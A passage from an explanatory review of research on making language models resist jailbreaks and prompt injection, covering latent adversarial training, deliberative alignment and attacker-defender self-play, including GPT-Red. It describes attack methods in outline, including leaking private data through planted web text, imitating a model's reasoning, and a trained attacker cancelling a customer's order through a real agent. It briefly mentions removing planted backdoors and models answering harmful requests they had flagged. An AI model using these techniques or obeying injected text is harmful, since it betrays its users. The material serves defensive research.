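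Latent adversarial training allows a wider range of changes. Let f(x) be the activations that a request x produces partway through the model, and let g be the rest of the model, which turns activations into a reply. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a fixed size, that makes a particular harmful reply h as likely as possible:

min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), h)

where the loss L is low when the reply is likely. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it gives a refusal r despite the change:

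min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), r)

Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers in much the same way, but their attacker changed the image instead of the activations inside the model. If training against changed activations succeeds, the model should resist any text that shifts its activations in a way the attacker tried, even text nobody has written yet. But developers don't know in advance which texts those are, and some changes to the activations may not correspond to any text.

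In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied such changes at four layers of the model and combined them with continuous attacks, which alter the numbers that represent the words of the request. They also trained a control model to refuse plain harmful requests, without attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

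| Attack | Original model | Plain refusal training | With attacks on internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, request asked plainly | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt strings | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG strings | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against optimized strings, but it didn't reduce PAIR's success rate, which the full method cut to 3.3%. None of the training requests had been reworded the way PAIR rewords them, so the drop is good evidence of transfer to an unseen attack family. The exact rates are less certain, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the replies their automated judge counted as successful attacks were harmless.

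The repair lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The repair needed nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2, the repair that trains on optimized strings, needed more than 6,500 times as much in the same study's Llama 2 experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent adversarial training to remove planted backdoors without knowing their triggers. Ordinary adversarial training had failed to do this in experiments by Hubinger and colleagues.

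People can still get past such defences. Sheshadri and colleagues found some working jailbreaks by hand, and red-teamers in a study by Li and colleagues beat defences including latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the activations behind harmful replies so that they no longer resemble the original ones. This disrupts a harmful reply as the model writes it.

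*MixAT* (2025) tries to make the training attacks more realistic by rewording requests and then adding continuous changes. It counts a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds, and by this measure it reports an attack success rate below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. *Steering Beyond the Support* deals with defences that adjust activations while the chatbot is in use. These defences usually learn from a fixed set of attacks and fail on new ones, so the paper's method simulates a jailbroken model's activations without using any known attack.

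### When plain requests are enough

AttentionSwitch, a defence by Obidov and colleagues, gives the clearest evidence that a defence can sometimes resist attack styles it wasn't trained on. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and strengthens or weakens a fifth of its attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. The researchers trained separate versions, each on 15 harmless and 15 harmful prompts, and changed only the kind of harmful prompt. The table shows the percentage of attacks rejected and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused, averaged over five models.

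| Harmful prompts in training | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | All nine attack types | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| GCG strings | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 11.4 |
| Five of each | 88.7 | 97.6 | 92.3 | 96.6 | 10.1 |

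Training on plain requests raised the overall rejection rate to 96.44%, almost the same as the 96.58% from training on all three kinds. The plain requests contained no jailbreaks, so a defence can evidently resist a style that its training never included. Style still mattered, since training on human-written jailbreaks instead of plain requests cut the failure rate on other human-written jailbreaks from 5.6% to 1.1%, and on PAIR, which neither version had trained on, from 6.2% to 1.5%. Each version used only 15 harmful prompts, so a different selection might have changed these results.

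Part of the explanation is that all five models already refused many attacks. The defence trains the model on refusals that the original model already gives, so it mainly strengthens existing behaviour. In the WildTeaming experiments, which started with a model that had not been trained to refuse, plain examples reduced the success of new jailbreaks only from 71.0% to 57.5%. The nine attack types are also not very diverse. Six use optimized strings, and none specifically tests ciphers, other languages or long conversations.

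The figures in the table come from static tests. The undefended models' scores for GCG and PAIR are the same in the static and adaptive tests, which suggests that the static prompts were written against the undefended models. Obidov and colleagues also ran new GCG and PAIR attacks against a defence trained on plain requests. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, again averaged over the five models.

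| Attack | No defence | Defended, static test | Defended, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| PAIR | 51.1 | 6.2 | 18.5 |

The defence still prevents well over half of the adaptive successes, but the static test made it look about three times as strong as it was. On Llama 3.1, PAIR succeeded 28.5% of the time without the defence. With the defence, it succeeded 1.7% of the time in the static test and 21.7% in the adaptive test, so most of the apparent protection disappeared. The remaining gain on that model is small enough to be due to chance. Neither attack was adapted as far as those of Nasr and colleagues, who tuned their methods to each defence. Obidov and colleagues ran no adaptive tests on the versions trained on jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether seeing a style in training helps more when the attacker can adapt.

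### Reasoning from a written policy

A model that reasons before it answers could decode a request written in a cipher that its safety training never covered, then apply the rule it already follows for plain language. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to do this. It first trained a model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then gave the model prompts together with the relevant safety policy, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and removed the policy from the prompts. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to recall the policy when the prompt doesn't include it. Reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning, using scores from another model that could read the policy.

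OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks without refusing harmless prompts. Most repairs improve either jailbreak resistance or the handling of harmless prompts at the expense of the other. But o1 also differed from those models in general ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy training contributed.

The company also reports strong generalization to situations outside the training data. In its published example, o1 receives a request in a simple letter cipher, decodes it in its reasoning, recognizes that the user wants help avoiding the police, and refuses. The example shows how reasoning can apply a rule to a request in an unfamiliar form, but not how often this happens or whether the safety training included ciphers. Reasoning can also lead to the wrong decision, as when o1 models identified requests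 phrased in the past tense as possibly harmful but answered them anyway.

Unfamiliar combinations of attacks are another weakness. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that also had this training. Combining attack styles raised the success rate from one in seven harm categories (14.3%) to five in seven (71.4%). They suggest that the combination overloads the model's reasoning, but they did not test this directly. The safety training may instead have covered too few combinations, the problem that *Adversarial Déjà Vu* tries to solve.

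Training models to behave well in general may also help. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits made models harder to steer towards harm, either through adversarial prompts or through further fine-tuning.

Smaller models can learn policy reasoning from larger ones, but they keep some of their old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven teacher models write policy-based reasoning and refusals, then trained six smaller student models on the results. A larger teacher did not always produce a safer student, but training on the smallest teacher's reasoning cut a 14-billion-parameter student's general performance by about half.

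When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, many prompts that got an unsafe reply on the first try got safe replies most of the time. So the repaired model often can refuse but doesn't do so reliably, which helps an attacker who tries repeatedly.

Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe replies to the student's original behaviour. The repaired model's activations were closer to the unrepaired model's at the end of an unsafe reply than at the end of a safe one. They therefore generated eight replies and kept the one whose final activations differed most from the unrepaired model's. This cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and by 22% to 48% on models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The same judge filtered the training data and scored the tests, so its errors affect both. The method also requires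 eight replies to every prompt, and before reinforcement learning it lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge.

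## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Most of the repairs described so far stop after one round of training, and an attacker can then look for a new attack that works. In self-play, the developer repeats the training. An attacking model trains to beat the chatbot, the chatbot trains on the attacks that worked, and the attacker trains again on the repaired chatbot. People can also supply the attacks, but a machine can run many more rounds.

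The usual worry is that each repair stops one kind of attack and another kind then succeeds. Training can still make progress if the chatbot keeps its old protection as it gains new protection, because the attacker then has fewer and fewer options. If the chatbot loses the old protection, the attacker can return to a trick from several rounds earlier, and the two models repeat the same attacks and defenses.

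### How rounds go in circles

Let F(A, M) be the failure rate of model M under attacker A. One round has two steps:

A_{t+1} = the attacker that maximizes F(A, M_t)

M_{t+1} = the model that minimizes F(A_{t+1}, M)

Real training only moves towards these targets. The second line includes only the newest attacker, so it doesn't penalize a model for forgetting how to resist earlier ones.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has three styles, role-play, cipher and persuasion, and each succeeds 60% of the time at first. Training the defender on a style cuts that style's success rate to 5%. In every later round without that style, the rate rises by 30 percentage points until it is back at 60%. The attacker always uses whichever style works best. The table gives the success rates of role-play, cipher and persuasion, in that order, after each round.

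| Round | Training on the newest style only | Training on every style found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 60, 60 | 5, 60, 60 |
| 2 | 35, 5, 60 | 5, 5, 60 |
| 3 | 60, 35, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 60, 35 | 5, 5, 5 |

If the defender trains only on the newest attack style, the attacker returns to role-play in round 4 and the cycle never ends. The developer may not notice, because every round cuts the current attack's success rate from 60% to 5%. Replaying old attacks during training prevents the cycle, and after three rounds no style works well.

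Replay protects only against styles that the attacker has already found. A fourth style could still succeed 60% of the time in either column, unless training on the first three carried over to it. If there are hundreds of styles, the attacker can keep finding new ones for hundreds of rounds without ever returning to an old one.

A developer can tell the two patterns apart by saving the attacker and the defender after each round and testing every attacker against every defender. The last defender resists all the earlier attackers if protection accumulates, but if training goes in circles, it resists the newest attacker and fails against an older one. The classifiers from the human rounds of 2019 passed a similar check.

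### Forgetting in a real system

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed this forgetting in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*. Their defender was a classifier trained to distinguish human replies on Reddit from machine-written ones, and their attacker was a language model trained to write replies that the classifier would label as human. When the classifier was trained only on the newest attacker's replies, its lowest accuracy against any past attacker was 41.0%, worse than guessing. A version trained on replies from all past attackers scored 85.3% on the same measure.

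Replay may not explain all of the improvement, because in the better version the researchers also reset the attacker to its starting point before each attack phase. Early attackers had often fooled the classifier with ungrammatical text, and an attacker that had learned to do this was hard to steer back to fluent replies.

The researchers tested the classifiers on replies from GPT-3, which had supplied no training replies. When GPT-3 always output the likeliest next word, the better classifier recognized 85.7% of its replies, compared with 69.9% for a classifier that had gone through no rounds. When GPT-3's words were sampled more randomly, the scores were 62.6% and 46.0%. The rounds therefore helped against an outside attacker, but the classifier was still only somewhat better than chance on the more varied replies.

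### Keeping a population of opponents

Replay can't stop the circling when no single model can resist every attack, as in the artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh analysed. Suppose a chatbot can guard against only one of the three styles at a time, and a guarded style succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker then uses an unguarded style and succeeds 60% of the time. The developer could instead keep three chatbots, each guarding against a different style, and pick one at random for each conversation. Every style would then succeed (5 + 60 + 60) / 3, or about 42%, of the time.

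Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, applied this idea to three-turn conversations. They kept all past attackers and defenders, and trained each new attacker against a random mix of past defenders and each new defender against a random mix of past attackers. An algorithm set the proportions so that neither side could gain much by changing only its own mix, which is approximately a Nash equilibrium. Over 15 iterations, the combined amount the two sides could still gain by switching to their best responses fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity score's scale.

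Training against one fixed opponent worked much worse. An attacker trained this way asked about stealing in 54.7% of its questions and about killing in 23.1%. A defender trained against a fixed attacker had an average toxicity score of −9.65 against that attacker, where anything below zero counts as harmless, but scored +7.43 against an attacker from the population.

The main tests matched the models against one another, and the human-written questions that opened each conversation came from the training set. Failures on those questions fell from 52% to 1%, while failures on later turns settled at about 10%. The defenders learned to handle this population of attackers, but these tests didn't measure how they would do against others. The equilibrium also depends on using the whole mix of defenders, so a company that released only one of them would lose some of the benefit.

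### Alternating rounds and simultaneous training

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a study at Meta, used a simpler loop and a larger model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. In each round, an attacking model wrote new prompts in the style of its earlier successes, and two scoring models rated the chatbot's replies for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe replies, and the chatbot on the replies that scored well on both.

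The researchers wrote about 2,400 prompts by hand and held out 700 of them for testing. After four rounds, the share of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts fell by up to 84.7% according to automatic scoring, and by 53.7% according to human judges. In each round, the chatbot's safety training used only that round's prompts, the same setup that led to forgetting in the invented example. The chatbot probably avoided forgetting because the attacker kept writing prompts similar to its earlier ones.

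Ge and colleagues had trained the attacker to respond to each prompt with another in the same category and style, which limited its search. The held-out prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the test covered new prompts but not new styles. By the last round, the chatbot's safety on the attacker's prompts had almost stopped improving. This could mean that few weaknesses remained, or that the attacker could no longer find them.

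*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate attack and repair phases with Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from each batch of exchanges. The model rewrites a given request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In both roles, it reasons privately before it writes, and a judge scores the outcome.

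The paper proves a guarantee for an idealized version of this game. The judge gives each reply a score r from −1 to 1. A negative score means the reply is unsafe, and a plain refusal gets 0. The defender tries to raise r and the attacker tries to lower it. Suppose training has reached a Nash equilibrium, and let v be the defender's average score.

- The defender could refuse everything and score 0. It can't gain by switching, so v ≥ 0.
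- The attacker could switch to any other prompt. It can't gain by switching either, so no prompt brings the defender's score below v.

The defender's score is therefore at least 0 on every possible prompt, including those nobody has tried, which no test could establish. But the argument assumes that the attacker can produce any prompt, while the real one only rewrites the requests it receives. It also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard in practice. And "safe" here means safe according to the judge, so the guarantee doesn't cover implicit toxicity that the judge can't recognize.

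A defender that refused everything would also satisfy the guarantee. To discourage this, the researchers gave the attacker harmless requests to disguise as well, and rewarded the attacker when the defender refused one. The rewards used in training therefore differ from those in the proof.

In tests on five Llama and Qwen models with 14 held-out safety benchmarks, Self-RedTeam reduced the attack success rate by up to 95% on models that had already had safety training. The model itself generated the attacks used to train the defender, so these published benchmarks are a more independent check than the tests by Ma and colleagues. Self-play also produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker increasingly relied on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

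### What changes from one round to the next

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) recorded which attack strategies succeeded in each of two rounds. Their attacker began with ideas GPT-4o extracted from ten jailbreak papers. Their defender began as a Llama model with circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful replies as the model writes them. To limit forgetting, they retrained the original defender in each round instead of continuing from the latest version.

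In the first round, fiction and role-play made up the largest group of successful strategies, at about 25%. After the repair, their share fell below 5%, and technical language and hypothetical questions became the most common. The attacker also succeeded much less often. Given eight attempts at each of 100 new requests, it beat the original defender on 73% of them and the repaired one on 4%. Its success rate rose to 9% after it was trained further, then fell to 7% after the second repair. The drop from 73% to 7% came from a stronger defender, because over the same period the attacker's success against another defended model, which took no part in the rounds, rose from 39% to 60%.

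The researchers also tested the defender on five published attack methods held out from training. The average success rate fell from 20.75% to 7.85%, but four of the methods had hardly worked on the original defender. Nearly all the improvement came from the fifth, whose success rate fell from 100% to 96% after the first round and 38% after the second. The 100% is a doubtful measure of harm because it came from a rule-based judge, while a language model used as a judge classified most of those attacks on the original defender as failures.

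*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) better tests whether rounds of this training protect against unseen attack families. It trains a guard, a classifier that screens prompts, and leaves the chatbot unchanged. The attacker keeps a list of written strategies that grows from 50 to 200. It collects strategies from public sources, combines and alters them, and keeps those that work on a small test model. Old strategies stay on the list, so later rounds still expose the guard to them.

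For the held-out test, the researchers excluded whole attack families from every stage and used them to disguise 100 harmful requests. The guard from the stage with 50 strategies let 54% of these prompts through, and the guard from the stage with 200 let 26% through. Part of the gain came from the attacker's access to the current guard, since 38% got through when the list of strategies grew without the guard's feedback. When the list stayed at 50 strategies, 49% got through. These results are good evidence that further rounds can widen protection. But the held-out prompts were fixed, and someone who could revise them after each failure would probably get more than 26% through.

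The guard provided this protection without blocking everything unusual. Nine tenths of its training prompts were harmless, and half of those were disguised. The finished guard allowed 80.0% of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal. It would have allowed 59.0% without the disguised harmless prompts in training, and 25.0% without any harmless prompts.

Qi and colleagues also tested their attacker on defenders that other teams had trained in two-sided games. With up to 60 tries per request, it succeeded on 92% of requests against the released model from Wang and colleagues' project and on 97% to 100% against three models from a similar project called MAGIC. The 92% isn't directly comparable with the 7% that Wang and colleagues measured, because the judges and the number of tries differed. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to judge a defender by how well it resists the attacker it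 was trained against.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

OpenAI has published the largest experiment of this kind. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues presented GPT-Red, an attacking model trained from GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. It mainly learned to attack agents by prompt injection.

Each training step starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or writing code, and one of several defending models. The training program chooses a place where an outsider could have planted text, such as a web page or an e-mail, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, revises them based on the results and submits one final attack. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that it broke the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker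 couldn't reach. Otherwise, the defender works on its task and encounters the attack along the way. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works. The defender gets one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so it isn't rewarded for giving up whenever something looks suspicious. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker made crude attempts to override the defender's instructions early in training, and only later used more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

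Two other results suggest real progress rather than a cycle, which could also produce dips and recoveries. The defender's score on held-out attacks rose almost steadily during training. When the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender, the later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new, so the attacker hadn't lost old skills as it gained new ones.

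The researchers also compared self-play with frozen attackers, which don't learn during training. One frozen attacker wrote its attacks without seeing the defender, and another could test and revise its attacks first. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning improved fastest and ended up the most robust. In *DARWIN*, an attacker that kept adapting to the guard also produced the best protection.

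With only one defender, however, the attacker often settled on a few strategies. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different attacks, which rewarded it for finding each one's particular weakness. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others. GPT-Red's skills also carried over to a real system outside its training. It attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including canceling another customer's order.

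### How well GPT-5.6 held up

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. It had done the same with earlier versions of the attacker for each model since GPT-5.2, so the releases form a slow series of rounds between attacker and defender. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Who or what wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
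| Held-out attacks, datasets and one whole domain | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks in the scenarios of a public contest | GPT-Red, attacking GPT-5.6 directly | Under 4% succeeded |
| Replayed attacks from the same contest | People, attacking older models | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | An attacker that specialized in this | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

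The scores in the first row are the lowest, and they may be the most informative because GPT-5.6 faced harder attacks and new settings. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left out of training one dataset from each broad area and the entire domain of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. On the worst of these tests, nearly half the attacks may have succeeded, though some errors in the labels and grading made a perfect score impossible. GPT-Red also wrote both the training and the test attacks, so the two sets may have resembled each other in many ways.

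The second row comes from an adaptive test, in which GPT-Red could probe GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. The attack success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards that surround its released products, so real attackers would face a harder job. The test's weakness is again that GPT-Red had also supplied the training data. A model could score well because it had become robust in general or because it had learned only GPT-Red's style of attack, much as the PAIR-trained model in the CHASE experiment had learned PAIR's.

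The test in the third row is the most independent of the four, because the people who wrote its attacks had no part in the training. Like any replay, though, it reuses existing attacks that were not adapted to the defender.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret, because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues report no version of GPT-5.6 trained without those attacks. The rise shows that OpenAI largely fixed a serious weakness it knew about, but it is not evidence of protection against weaknesses GPT-Red missed.

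All four rows concern prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that unfold over several turns and attacks that use images, and OpenAI plans to extend its training in these areas. Of these, jailbreaks are the most relevant to chatbots giving harmful replies, and evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that they were still a serious weakness shortly before GPT-5.6. With up to 60 tries per request, the attacker in *DARWIN* succeeded on 93.7% of harmful requests to GPT-5.5, which had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. It succeeded on 93.0% with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 78.2% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5's training against prompt injection clearly didn't stop jailbreaks, but nobody can tell whether it helped a little or not at all without a copy of the model that skipped that training.
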